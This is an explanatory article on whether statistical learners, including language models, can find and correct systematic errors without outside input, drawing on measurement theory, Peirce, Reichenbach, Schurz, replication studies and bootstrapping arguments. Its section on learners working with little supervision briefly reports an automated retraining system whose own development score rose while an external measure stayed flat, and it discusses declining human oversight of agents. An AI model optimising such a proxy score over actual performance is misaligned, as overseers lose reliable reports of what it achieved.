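# Can statistical learners correct their own systematic errors without outside input?

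## What would it mean for a learner to correct itself without outside input?

A statistical learner is a system that forms predictions or beliefs from data by a fixed updating rule. Examples include weather models, spam filters and the language models behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. All learners make errors, and many of these shrink as data accumulate. Others persist because they come from the instrument that gathers the data, the assumptions built into the learner, or the signal it learns to satisfy. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have asked whether a learner can find and remove these persistent errors by itself or needs correction from outside. Their answers seem to contradict each other, often because they define "outside" differently.

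### How a learner forms beliefs

Every learner has a hypothesis class, the set of explanations it can choose from. If a program fits straight lines to points on a graph, its class is the set of all straight lines, and it will never produce a curve, however many points it gets. Statisticians call it misspecification when the truth lies outside the class.

A Bayesian learner also starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before any data come in. Díaz-Pachón, Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical learning does not always entail knowledge*, treat the hypotheses as possible worlds, exactly one of which is the real one. When data arrive, the learner multiplies the prior probability of each world by the probability that such a world would have produced those data, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. This is Bayes' rule:

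P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D)

Here h is a hypothesis, D is the data, and P(D) is the probability of the data averaged over all the hypotheses. The left-hand side is the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next round. The rule moves probability around within the hypothesis class but never adds hypotheses to it, and any hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays there.

Many learners need labels as well. A label is the correct answer attached to an example, such as the diagnosis attached to an X-ray. Learners that output probabilities should also be calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, events given a 30 percent chance should happen 30 percent of the time. Checking calibration requires knowing the outcomes, and the theorems about forecasters that keep themselves calibrated assume that the forecaster receives them.

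### An error that does not average out

A person who weighs 70 kg steps onto a bathroom scale that reads 2 kg too high. Each reading also has a random error of about 1 kg, upward as often as downward, so the display might show 73.1, then 71.4, then 72.2. Averaging n readings reduces the random error to about 1/√n kg, which is 0.1 kg for 100 readings and 0.01 kg for 10,000. It doesn't reduce the 2 kg error, however many readings the person takes.

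The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the official vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the part of measurement error that over repeated measurements "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner". It notes that random error, which varies unpredictably, is usually assumed to average zero. A learner's error is systematic if it keeps its direction as data accumulate. Repeat measures cannot reduce this type of error, according to the Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program's *Types of Measurement Error*. If people consistently under-report what they eat on a diet questionnaire, for example, asking them again will not help.

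A Bayesian learner that keeps reading the scale becomes more and more certain of the wrong weight. Suppose it considers only two hypotheses, 70 kg and 72 kg, gives them equal priors, and assumes under both that the scale is accurate. A single reading of 72.5 favours 72 kg by about 20 to 1. After 100 readings with an average of 72, the odds exceed 10^86 to 1. The learner applies Bayes' rule correctly at every step, but it reaches the wrong answer because both hypotheses include the false assumption that the scale is accurate.

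Widening the class of models a learner considers removes its overconfidence but doesn't correct its error. Suppose the learner allows for an offset in the scale, with a prior centred on zero and a spread of 1 kg, and starts with no view about the person's weight. If the readings average 72 kg, it will settle on that weight, give or take 1 kg. More readings won't narrow that range, because they determine only the sum of the weight and the offset.

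In more complicated learners, lasting error has several sources. In *Epistemic Errors of Imperfect Multitask Learners When Distributions Shift*, Sloman, Caprio and Kaski (2026) measure a learner's reducible error, e, by the largest gap, over all events, between the probability the learner gives an event and its true probability in the current task. They prove that for any margin α, the chance that e reaches α + B + C + D is at most V/α², where V reflects how much the tasks vary among themselves. B is the error of even the best hypothesis in the class, C is the learner's remaining distance from that hypothesis, often because data are scarce, and D is distribution shift, the difference between the learner's training data and the data it now receives. More data of the same kind can reduce C but do not change B or D. The learner generally cannot calculate these terms for itself because, as Sloman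 and colleagues point out, a learner with enough information to do so would already have solved its learning problem.

### Errors that the data cannot reveal

An error is identifiable when the available data, together with the stated assumptions, determine it. No learner can tell apart two situations that produce the same data. A 70 kg person on a scale that reads 2 kg heavy and a 72 kg person on an accurate scale produce the same pattern of readings, however many are taken. A different kind of data can reveal the error. Suppose two people weigh themselves separately and then together. The sum of the separate readings includes the offset twice and the joint reading includes it once, so the difference between them is the offset, 2 kg. This test needs no known weight, only the assumptions that weights add up and that the offset is the same for every load. If the scale instead read 3 percent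 heavy, the separate readings would sum to the joint reading and the test would not detect the error. The formal results on learning from unlabelled data depend on assumptions of this sort.

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, built such a pair of situations. Their learner searched a synthetic landscape for the best region, choosing each measurement based on earlier ones. In the 19 runs they kept for analysis, it ranked a broad, easily reached region A above a narrow, remote region B, although B was better. The researchers then made a twin of each landscape that had the same measurements at the same places, but in which A was better. The learner again ranked A first, this time correctly, but nothing in its records could distinguish the twin from the original.

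Correct answers can hide an error too. The learner with the faulty scale seems justified in being sure that the person weighs more than 65 kg. This is true, but the learner believes it because it wrongly believes the person weighs 72 kg. Díaz-Pachón and colleagues call this learning without knowledge, where the learner is right about the proposition but wrong about which world is the real one. They show that when relevant features of the world stay hidden, a learner may become fully certain of a true proposition and still be unable to identify the true explanation.

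### Noticing an error and removing it

Detecting an error means noticing that it exists, and repairing it means changing the belief or the program so that the error goes away. Someone who sees that an empty scale reads 2.0 has detected the offset, and turning the dial back repairs it. Detection needs a point of comparison. Teaching material from Iowa State University points out that observing a pattern in an error requires some knowledge of the true value. With the empty scale, the true load is known to be zero.

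A learner can correct an error without detecting it. A Bayesian learner that starts with a lopsided prior will usually overcome it with enough data, provided the truth is identifiable and among the hypotheses it considers, but it never identifies the prior as a mistake. A learner can also detect an error and fail to correct it. In the experiments of *Feedback Friction* (2025), researchers told language models that their answers were wrong, sometimes with more detail, and the models struggled to make full use of the feedback. Detection can also depend on where the error appears. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models caught mistakes that researchers presented to them from outside, but missed the same mistakes in their own output.

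Zhang and colleagues tested the two abilities separately. They first compared the learner's ranking of A and B with the truth, without updating the learner, and found the error in all 19 runs. Then they added true measurements and retrained. Up to ten measurements at random places never corrected the ranking. One measurement near B corrected it in 13 runs, and five corrected it in all 19. The researchers knew beforehand which belief to challenge and where to measure, but a learner on its own lacks that knowledge.

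A learner that corrects an error may still repeat it later. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) makes persistence a separate requirement, because a chatbot can criticise and revise an answer on request without gaining any lasting tendency to avoid the mistake.

### What a learner can receive

The table lists what a learner may receive after it has started work, from material that contains no judgement of its answers to explicit verdicts on them. Everything below the first row is outside input, meaning information the learner did not produce.

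| Input | Example for a program that reads chest X-rays |
|---|---|
| Its own outputs only | Its earlier diagnoses, which it rereads and scores |
| Unlabelled inputs | New X-rays with no diagnosis attached |
| Outcomes of its predictions | Later records of which patients fell ill |
| Labels | X-rays with the correct diagnosis attached |
| Verdicts from an exact checker | None exists for diagnosis; in mathematics, a program that accepts or rejects each step of a proof |
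| Verdicts from people or other models | A radiologist's opinion of its diagnosis, or another program's |

An input in a lower row is not necessarily more trustworthy. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) rank checking signals by reliability and put proof checkers first. Tests that run a program come second, because a wrong program can still pass them. Learned judges, such as other language models, come third, and a model's own confidence comes last. The signals at the top of this ranking cover the fewest tasks.

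Labels do not always expose a learner's systematic error. Zhang and colleagues trained a program on real chest X-rays with their original diagnoses, but selected the images so that all the enlarged hearts came from one X-ray view and all the normal ones from another. The program scored 97.9 percent on further images with the same pattern and about 40 percent when the researchers broke the link between view and diagnosis. It had apparently learned to recognise the view, and the training labels could not correct this because they matched the view equally well. Verdicts from others carry a different risk, because a learner that adopts another agent's beliefs learns what that agent thinks. Díaz-Pachón and colleagues argue that this is not the same as learning about the world.

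### Two readings of the question

Read strictly, "without outside input" means the learner is in a closed loop, where after the start it receives only its own outputs and judgements. A looser reading allows new data, sometimes with outcomes attached, as long as nobody tells the learner that its method is wrong. Whether the learner can correct itself may depend on which reading is used. For example, if a scale is always off by the same amount, its user can't find the error by recalculating old readings of one person's weight, but could find it without being told by continuing to weigh people, alone and in pairs.

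Researchers draw the boundary of a closed loop in different places. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) considers a system with no inputs or outputs. An outside observer assesses the system but does not feed the assessment back, so the learner has to rely on internal proxies for the observer's purpose, such as a reward function. Schaul argues that such feedback can correct the learner's behaviour but not errors in the feedback itself. One of Schaul's examples, however, includes a proof checker. A program writes mathematical proofs, earns a point for each new one that the checker accepts, and works towards proving the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved at the time. The system counts as closed because the checker is inside it.

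Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, would call the same arrangement open. They treat a loop as closed to the extent that its training targets, evaluators and evidence all come from one family of models, with no independent signal of correctness. A proof checker provides such a signal because it can reject a derivation however confident the model is, and so do the rules of chess, which determine who won when a program plays itself. The disagreement is about terminology, since both descriptions fit the same machine. If outside input means information the learner did not produce, the checker's verdicts are outside input even when the checker runs on the same computer.

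"Closed loop" also has two other meanings, which causes confusion. Chen and colleagues call a loop closed when a system applies its own changes without human review, whatever evidence it receives. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) uses the engineering sense, in which a closed-loop system constantly compares its internal model with observations of the world and so depends on outside input. The term "self-correction" is similarly ambiguous in research on language models. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that researchers use it both for models that revise their answers alone and for models that get help from tools or web searches.

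The strict reading still leaves room for self-correction. Reprocessing old data cannot create information about the world that the data and the learner's background knowledge lacked, but Zenil and colleagues stress that it can make more of the information they do contain usable. For example, a long list with a single 1 determines where the 1 is, but a program that has read only a tenth of the list may not have found it. A learner that rechecks its arithmetic is in much the same position, because the information it already has determines the right answer.

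Chen and colleagues describe a case that fits the looser reading. An automated system spent several weeks retraining a language model without human involvement, keeping the changes that raised its own development score. Partway through, that score was reaching record highs while an external measure of performance stayed flat. The system detected the mismatch and began to treat a high development score as evidence against a candidate. Nobody had told it that its method was failing, but it had the external measure.

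### Learners at work with little supervision

Learners now do much work that no person checks step by step. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code being merged into its codebase. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, language models that act through software tools, complete without human help 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours, but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks of one type.

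Businesses are divided over how much to rely on automated checks. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, describes an August survey of organisations that use autonomous agents. In that survey, 56 percent of respondents already let some changes to live systems go ahead on automated evaluation alone or were preparing to do so within a year, down from 75 percent in July. Human review, the obvious alternative, cannot be assumed to be good. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the design of current agents makes effective oversight difficult and that long use of automation erodes the skills overseers need.

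## Does induction correct its own mistakes in the long run?

Weighing a person repeatedly on a faulty scale makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the scale's error. Several philosophers have nonetheless argued that induction, the practice of drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones, corrects its own mistakes with continued use. If they are right, they have an answer to the best-known argument against trusting induction at all.

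### Hume's problem

The Scottish philosopher David Hume first published that argument in 1739. One of Hume's examples is bread. Every loaf a person has eaten so far was nourishing, so the person expects the next loaf to be nourishing as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs the case against this inference premise by premise. In shortened form it runs:

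1. Every argument is either demonstrative, so that denying its conclusion is a contradiction, or probable, so that it rests on experience.
2. The inference about bread presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.
3. No demonstrative argument establishes this resemblance, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction.
4. Any probable argument for the resemblance already presupposes it, and so goes in a circle.
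5. An inference is unjustified if it presupposes something for which there is no argument.

So the inference about bread is unjustified. The past success of induction doesn't justify it either, because inferring future success from past success is itself an induction. (Whether a method may ever be used to justify itself is a separate dispute.) Hume accepted that people reason inductively and that this generally works, but he attributed the reasoning to habit.

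Defenders of self-correction usually dispute the last premise. They claim that people misled by induction will eventually get the right answer if they keep reasoning the same way, though they don't argue that the next loaf of bread will nourish anyone.

### Two promises about the long run

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce claimed in the nineteenth century that induction corrects its own mistakes in the long run. *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis* (Mayo, 2005) quotes the central passage, in which Peirce grants that an inductive conclusion may be wrong at any stage but argues that "the further application of the same method must correct the error".

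One of Peirce's cases is an urn with an unknown proportion of white balls. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and repeats. If the draws are random and independent, the proportion of white balls in a large sample is very probably close to the proportion in the urn. With 1,000 draws, it is within about 3 percentage points roughly 95 percent of the time or more, whatever the urn contains. Later draws also reduce the effect of an unlucky start. If an urn is half white and the first ten balls are all white, the estimate starts at 100 percent, but another 990 draws split evenly bring it down to 50.5 percent. The only outside input is new observations, since nobody reveals the true proportion.

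In 1938 the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach dropped the assumption of random draws. Under his straight rule, if m of the first n cases had some feature, one posits that the feature's long-run frequency is m/n. The table applies this rule to ten tosses of a drawing pin, where 1 means that the pin landed point up. The last column shows the estimates from a rival rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, (m + 1)/(n + 2).

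| Toss | Result | Straight rule | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

After three tosses the straight rule posits that the pin always lands point up, and the fourth toss corrects it. Suppose that the frequency m/n approaches some limit p as the tosses continue. By the definition of a limit, for any margin of error there is a toss after which m/n stays within that margin of p. The straight rule always posits m/n, so its posits stay within the margin too. This proof assumes nothing about pins or randomness.

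Some sequences have no limiting frequency. If a machine prints one 1, then two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, the frequency of 1s swings between roughly one third and two thirds forever. Reichenbach answered that no method can find a limit that doesn't exist, so a person loses nothing by using the straight rule. He compared this person to a physician who can't promise that an operation will save a patient but knows that nothing else could. Philosophers call this argument a vindication of induction, to distinguish it from the justification Hume asked for.

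### What the guarantee leaves open

Salmon acknowledges in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction* that Reichenbach's arguments did not persuade most other philosophers. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) also judges that the straight-rule argument was not convincing.

One difficulty is that infinitely many other rules converge to the same limit. Laplace's estimate differs from the straight rule's by (n − 2m)/(n(n + 2)), which shrinks to zero as n grows, so it converges whenever the straight rule does. The same is true of a rule that estimates 5 percent for the first billion tosses, whatever the results, and then switches to the straight rule. Reichenbach replied that the straight rule is the simplest to use and carries the smallest risk. Simplicity is a reasonable way to break a tie, but it is not evidence that the simplest rule's estimate is closer to the truth at the tenth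 toss.

The guarantee also doesn't specify how many observations are needed. A frequency of 0.60 after ten tosses, or ten billion, is compatible with any limit from 0 to 1, because infinitely many tosses remain. With Peirce's urn, by contrast, we can estimate the likely error after 1,000 balls because the draws are random. But that estimate depends on how the balls were drawn, and Hume would ask why we should expect future draws to behave the same way.

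Lin's *Convergence to the Truth* sets out a reply to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's 1945 complaint about timing. Suppose an observer examines ravens one at a time to judge whether all ravens are black, and any nonblack ravens there are will eventually include one the observer sees. No method can guarantee the right answer after a fixed number of ravens, because the next one could always be the first white one. But a method can be guaranteed to settle on the truth eventually, though this may take longer in some worlds than in others. Ordinary induction meets this weaker standard by answering "all black" until a counterexample appears, but unfortunately so do methods that behave absurdly for a while first.

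Lin's remedy is to require stability, meaning that a method never abandons the truth once it has reached it. A method that answers "not all black" after five black ravens violates this requirement. If all ravens are black, the method must eventually switch to "all black", say after the twentieth raven, or it would never find the truth. But it would make the same switch in a world where the first twenty ravens are black and the thirtieth is white, and there it would abandon the true answer it had held since the fifth raven. Stability is a requirement on long-run behavior, but it therefore also rules out the absurd answer at the fifth raven.

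This is an advance on Reichenbach, but it only identifies answers to avoid. An observer who avoids them may still be wrong at any given moment and have no way of knowing. The result also applies only if the observer cares about stability, and the standards have to be weaker in statistical problems such as the urn, where the observer can't determine the exact truth.

### Matching the best available method

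The straight rule never converges on a limit for the machine that prints doubling blocks of 1s and 0s, yet anyone who spots the pattern can predict nearly every symbol. Reichenbach considered a similar case, a soothsayer who reliably foretells events, and answered that people would still need induction to check the soothsayer's record. Checking a record is induction about methods rather than events, and the philosopher Gerhard Schurz has built a theory on this distinction.

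Schurz calls the approach meta-induction. He aims for a strategy that predicts as well in the long run as the best method available, no matter what happens. He does not claim that induction is reliable, since Hume's argument rules that out. A meta-inductivist scores several forecasting methods and averages their predictions, weighting each method by how far its record exceeds the meta-inductivist's own and ignoring those that fall short. Suppose the meta-inductivist has averaged 70 points out of 100, while method A has averaged 80, B 72 and C 50. A then gets a weight of 10, B a weight of 2 and C none. If A now gives rain a 90 percent chance and B gives it 30 percent, the combined forecast is (10 × 90 + 2 × 30)/12, or 80 percent.

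Sterkenburg proves a guarantee for a closely related scheme. Each method starts with a weight w, and the combined forecast is the weighted sum of the probabilities that the methods give to a sequence of outcomes. It therefore gives any sequence at least w times the probability that the method gave it. After every outcome, each method and the combined forecast are penalised by −log of the probability they gave to that outcome, so the combined forecast's total penalty exceeds the method's by at most −log w. With four methods that start with equal weights, the excess is never more than two bits. Unlike Reichenbach's proof, this one bounds performance at every finite time and for every sequence.

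Meta-induction's guarantee limits only how much worse it can do than the methods it combines. If all four methods are bad, the combination may be just as bad. Suppose the methods predict tomorrow's temperature and the official thermometer reads two degrees high. The scheme will favour whichever method best predicts the faulty readings, because those readings are the outcomes it receives. Given a record of outcomes, meta-induction can correct misplaced trust in a method, but it can't correct errors in the record.

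Schurz also tries to justify ordinary induction. He argues that its methods have outperformed the alternatives so far, so a meta-inductivist should favour them. One objection, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that this argument supports ordinary induction only for the next prediction, and only if induction's lead is so large that the combined forecast is almost the same as the inductive one. Schurz's original theorems also cover only a finite pool of methods, and a proof by the philosopher Hilary Putnam implies that no computable strategy can match every computable method.

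### When the sample is biased

In Peirce's urn, more draws help because each ball is equally likely to be drawn. Suppose instead that half the balls are white, but the white ones are slightly sticky, so a hand picks each of them twice as often as each black one. The proportion of white in the sample then approaches two thirds, and more draws make this wrong estimate more precise without correcting it.

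Peirce knew about this problem and argued that it weakens the conclusion without destroying it. If someone drawing from the urn knows only that no ball is more than twice as likely to come up as any other, a sample that is two thirds white means that the urn is between 50 and 80 percent white. If the sample is 95 percent white, the range narrows to about 90 to 97 percent, which fits Peirce's remark, reported by Mayo, that the damage is smaller near the extremes. More draws don't narrow either range, and the twofold limit has to come from knowledge that the draws don't provide.

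Peirce's remedy was to take another sample by a different method. Two methods will probably err in different ways, so if they agree, the answer is presumably near the truth. This is good practice, but it doesn't work if the methods share a fault. For example, a telephone poll and an online poll may agree closely because the same kind of person refuses to answer both.

Sometimes a bias is visible in the data themselves. Peirce's example is a census in which far more men gave their age as 21 than as 20, although people usually prefer round numbers. Mayo explains how a statistician can detect and repair this error. Ages in a population normally vary smoothly from one year to the next, and young men had reasons to pass for 21, so the statistician estimates how many of the reported 21-year-olds were really 20 and moves them back, without checking any birth certificates. The repair does require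 background knowledge about populations and about young men, and it works because the false reports were concentrated at one age. If everybody had added exactly two years, the curve would have stayed smooth and the census would have shown no sign of the error.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo, who defends Peirce on this point, also gives the example of checking a scale against known weights. The known weights act as labels, a much stronger kind of outside input than another reading of an unknown weight.

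### From proportions to theories

Even if sampling corrects estimates of proportions, scientists mostly want to know whether their theories are true. Laudan (1981), in *Peirce and the trivialization of the self-corrective thesis*, argues that Peirce claimed self-correction for scientific method in general but showed it only for estimating proportions. A sample that proves an estimate wrong also supplies a better one, whereas an experiment that refutes a theory of light supplies no new theory. Laudan therefore distinguishes the strong thesis that science has a method for finding a truer replacement from the weaker thesis that science can tell whether a proposed replacement is closer to the truth.

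The philosopher Karl Popper assumed that there is no method for replacing a refuted theory with a better one. In his account, scientists guess at theories and then try to refute them, without using induction. Refutation shows that a theory is wrong, but correcting the error requires someone to think of a better guess. The account also requires scientists to be honest. *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2019) points out that astrology is falsifiable too, and faults people for clinging to theories that have failed.

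Popper avoids Hume's problem by denying that a theory's survival of many tests is evidence that it is correct or reliable. For him, survival shows only that the theory has a good past record. But an engineer who must choose between two unrefuted theories of metal fatigue needs a reason to rely on one of them. Treating past survival as that reason would be induction, and without it the engineer has no better basis for choosing than a coin toss.

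Mayo thinks that Peirce offers a way out, because critics have misunderstood what "long run" means in the self-corrective thesis. They picture one sample growing towards infinity, whereas Mayo means how often a test of a given size would mislead if it were repeated, which a researcher can use to assess the result in hand. A hypothesis passes a severe test when the data fit it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the hypothesis were false. If ten well-calibrated scales all show no change in a person's weight, that is already good evidence of no gain beyond what such scales can detect, without further weighings. Peirce dismissed the opposite case, accepting a claim merely because nothing has refuted it yet, as the "pooh-pooh argument".

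Severity also explains why it matters how researchers select data. Mayo imagines researchers who want to show that hormone treatment benefits women. They look through 20 health measures and report one on which treated women do better, by a margin that would arise by chance only 5 percent of the time on any single measure. If the treatment does nothing, the chance that at least one of 20 independent measures looks this good is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. The hypothesis would therefore probably have passed this test even if it were false. Peirce had guarded against this by requiring researchers to choose the property to test before seeing the sample.

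This is a better defence than the appeal to an infinite future, and it applies to theories, since researchers can test a theory's claims one at a time. It answers Laudan's weaker thesis more fully than the strong one, because severe testing doesn't produce a replacement for a theory that fails. It also makes self-correction depend on people knowing which errors to look for. Mayo describes a growing repertoire of known mistakes and ways to check for them, which doesn't include faults that nobody has thought of.

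### A community that repeats its experiments

Mayo argues that researchers who have mistaken chance for a real effect will discover their mistake when they can't reproduce the effect. Romero tested that idea in *Can the Behavioral Sciences Self-Correct?* (2016), using computer simulations of scientific communities. The simulated scientists use frequentist statistics, the family of methods that includes the significance test. They repeat an experiment and pool the published results in a meta-analysis, a weighted average across studies. Whether this average converged on the truth depended on social conditions, namely the resources available, the biases of experimenters and the norms of publication.

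A later version of the model shows how large the errors can be. It simulates experiments that compare two groups of people, and measures the effect as the difference between the groups' averages in standard deviations. The true effect is either zero or 0.41, a typical size in behavioural research. Well-funded experiments have 156 people in each group. Poorly funded ones have 36, which gives them a 40 percent chance of detecting the effect when it is real. The table shows what the community believes after 25 published experiments.

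| True effect | People per group | Results that reach publication | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 156 or 36 | All | Close to 0.41 |
| 0.41 | 36 | Significant only | About 0.65 |
| 0 | 156 or 36 | Significant only, in either direction | Close to 0 |
| 0 | 156 | Significant and positive only | About 0.25 |
| 0 | 36 | Significant and positive only | About 0.55 |

In the last row, the community believes in a medium-sized effect that doesn't exist, and further replication can't correct this belief. With 36 people per group, a result counts as significant only if the measured effect is at least 0.47. Every published effect is therefore at least that large, and so is their average, whether there are 25 results or 25,000. The third row comes out right only because chance findings of positive and negative effects are equally common and cancel in the average.

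Publishing just 20 to 30 percent of the non-significant results removes most of the inflation. Switching to Bayesian statistics also helps. In the Bayesian version, scientists withhold a result only if it favours neither hypothesis by at least three to one, so strong evidence for no effect still reaches the meta-analysis. This benefit disappears if journals refuse to print evidence of no effect, and no statistical method can settle whether they will.

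Replications suggest that published findings contain a good deal of error. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports repeated tests of 274 positive claims from papers published between 2009 and 2018. The new tests found a significant result in the original direction for 151 of the claims, or 55.1 percent. Most of the new studies were large enough to detect an effect of the reported size almost every time, so chance explains few of the failures unless the original papers had exaggerated their effects. The researchers had their plans reviewed before they began, the sort of precaution Peirce recommended.

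## Can a reasoner use its own methods to check those methods?

Hume found that defending induction by its past success is circular, and the same problem arises whenever a person uses some other source of belief to check that source's own record. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, calls an argument for a source's reliability epistemically circular if people have to rely on the source to establish the premises. Such an argument doesn't include its conclusion among its premises, but anyone who uses it is already trusting the source in practice.

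The philosopher Jonathan Vogel published the standard example in 2000. Roxanne's car has a fuel gauge that works, but she has no reason to think it works and no other way of telling how much fuel she has. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes the tank is full, and she notes that the reading and the tank agree. The next day the gauge reads "¼", and she again notes that they agree. After ten days she has recorded ten correct readings out of ten, and she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

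Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and almost all of them think Roxanne has learned nothing about her gauge. They disagree about where she went wrong. In 2002 Stewart Cohen argued that the problem affects every theory that allows people to gain knowledge from a source before they know the source is reliable.

### The argument premise by premise

In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Barnett (2013) breaks Roxanne's reasoning into four premises. If all four are true, she is justified in believing that the gauge is reliable.

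| Premise | Who rejects it |
|---|---|
| 1. On the first day, Roxanne is justified in believing that the tank is full. | Barnett, who holds that nobody may trust such a source without prior reason to think it reliable |
| 2. If so, she is justified in believing that the gauge was right that day. | Philosophers such as Robert Nozick, who deny that support for a belief always extends to what the belief entails |
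| 3. If so, she is justified in believing that the gauge made no errors in ten days. | Anyone who thinks that small risks of error add up too far over ten days, a reply that Jonathan Weisberg considered but did not endorse |
| 4. If so, she is justified in believing that the gauge is reliable. | Weisberg, on the most natural reading of a rule against feeding a source's outputs into the case for that source |

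James Van Cleve accepts the conclusion instead, on the ground that theories which block it lead to scepticism.

Rejecting premise 2 has some appeal. A person who sees a red wall can deduce that it isn't a white wall under red light, but looking at the wall can't rule that out, since a white wall under red light would look the same. Perhaps Roxanne's deduction fails in a similar way. Barnett replies that Roxanne still can't coherently believe that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full while staying undecided about whether the two match. If the deduction doesn't justify her belief that they match, something else must.

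Premise 3 is hard to fault here because the risks of error are too small. A gauge that is right 99.9 percent of the time has about a 99 percent chance of being right ten times in a row. For premise 4, suppose the gauge has five possible readings and an unreliable gauge picks among them at random. Its chance of being right on all ten days would be (1/5)^10, or about 1 in 9.8 million. So if Roxanne were entitled to believe that the gauge had a perfect record, she could hardly remain unsure whether it was reliable.

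That leaves premise 1, and Barnett's case against it is the most convincing, at least for gauges. Barnett argues that confidence in a source should equal its expected reliability, the average of its possible reliabilities weighted by their probabilities. If Roxanne thinks the gauge is equally likely to be always right or random, and that all five fuel levels are equally likely, its expected reliability is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/5, or 0.6, so she should be 60 percent confident in each reading. The readings should not change her opinion of the gauge, because a perfect gauge and a random one would each show "full" on about a fifth of the days.

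### A test that the gauge could fail

Roxanne knew before she began that she would find agreement every day. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum argues that this is at least part of what is wrong with her procedure, because an investigation can support a claim only if it could also undermine it. Titelbaum calls an investigation "no-lose" if the investigator starts without justification for the claim, knows that the investigation won't justify denying it, and knows that the investigation will justify the claim if the claim is true.

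In one of Titelbaum's examples, a king wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell true stories of seduction if he is one, and to invent convincing stories if he isn't. The king will hear stories of seduction either way, so they are no evidence that the jester is a ladies' man, even if they happen to be true.

Vogel had raised a difficulty for this diagnosis. People know that they are conscious, even though the process that gives them this knowledge could never show that they aren't. Titelbaum answers that anyone who can investigate whether they are conscious already has justification for believing it, so the first condition fails, whereas Roxanne starts out without justification.

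A test of the gauge must have a possible result that would count against it. If Roxanne puts a dipstick in the tank, a reliable gauge will match it, and a random one will match only one time in five. Starting from even odds, one match raises the probability that the gauge is reliable to about 83 percent, and ten matches raise the odds to about 9.8 million to 1. A single clear mismatch rules out a perfect gauge. These figures assume that the dipstick is accurate, and the test would be worthless if someone had marked it by copying the gauge.

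The dipstick reading is outside input relative to the gauge, which didn't produce it. For Roxanne as a whole, it is one more observation made with her own eyes. *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* makes such cross-checking a general requirement, under which a reliable method justifies beliefs only if the person has tested it appropriately with other methods.

### Sources that nothing else can check

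Cross-checking fails when the source being checked is perception itself. Alston imagines someone who believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. Another person can look, or a camera can photograph the scene, but both checks rely on perception, since somebody has to look at the photograph. Successful predictions don't help either, because people have to observe whether they came true. Alston calls a source basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises drawn from that source. Memory, introspection and reasoning are probably basic too.

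Alston nonetheless thinks that a circular argument can justify trust in perception. He assumes that people who seem to see a tree are justified in believing there is one, unless they have reasons against it, even if they have no prior view about whether perception is reliable. They can then justifiably infer from a good record of such beliefs that perception is reliable. Alston defends this assumption by arguing that if every belief needed prior justification for trusting its source, that justification would need another, without end. The circular argument won't persuade someone who seriously doubts the senses, because they won't accept its premises.

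This amounts to accepting premise 1 for perception, and even Barnett is willing to treat a person's own faculties more leniently than gauges. But justifying a faculty this way doesn't reveal its errors. Alston mentions people who observe under persistently abnormal conditions and can't tell. They could compile as good a record for their eyesight as everyone else.

### Evidence that one's own reasoning is faulty

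Philosophers call evidence about the quality of one's own thinking higher-order evidence. Their standard example is a pilot, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* names Aisha. She calculates from her dials and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, and her readings do make this 99 percent likely. She then sees from her altitude that she may be short of oxygen, which impairs reasoning while leaving people feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do such calculations at that altitude are right only half the time.

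David Christensen and Adam Elga, among others, think Aisha should become much less confident. Before working through the problem, she could have estimated from the circumstances alone how likely she was to get it right. On Elga's approach, her confidence in her conclusion should equal that estimate, which here is 50 percent. This approach resembles Barnett's rule for gauges, with Aisha's own reasoning as the gauge.

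The rule requires her to set the calculation aside when she judges how reliable she is. Otherwise she could argue that the figures show she has enough fuel, that she concluded the same, and that she must therefore be immune to the thin air. Roxanne reasoned the same way about her gauge. A colleague on the ground, who has the same figures but isn't breathing thin air, can stay confident. This is how higher-order evidence differs from ordinary evidence about fuel.

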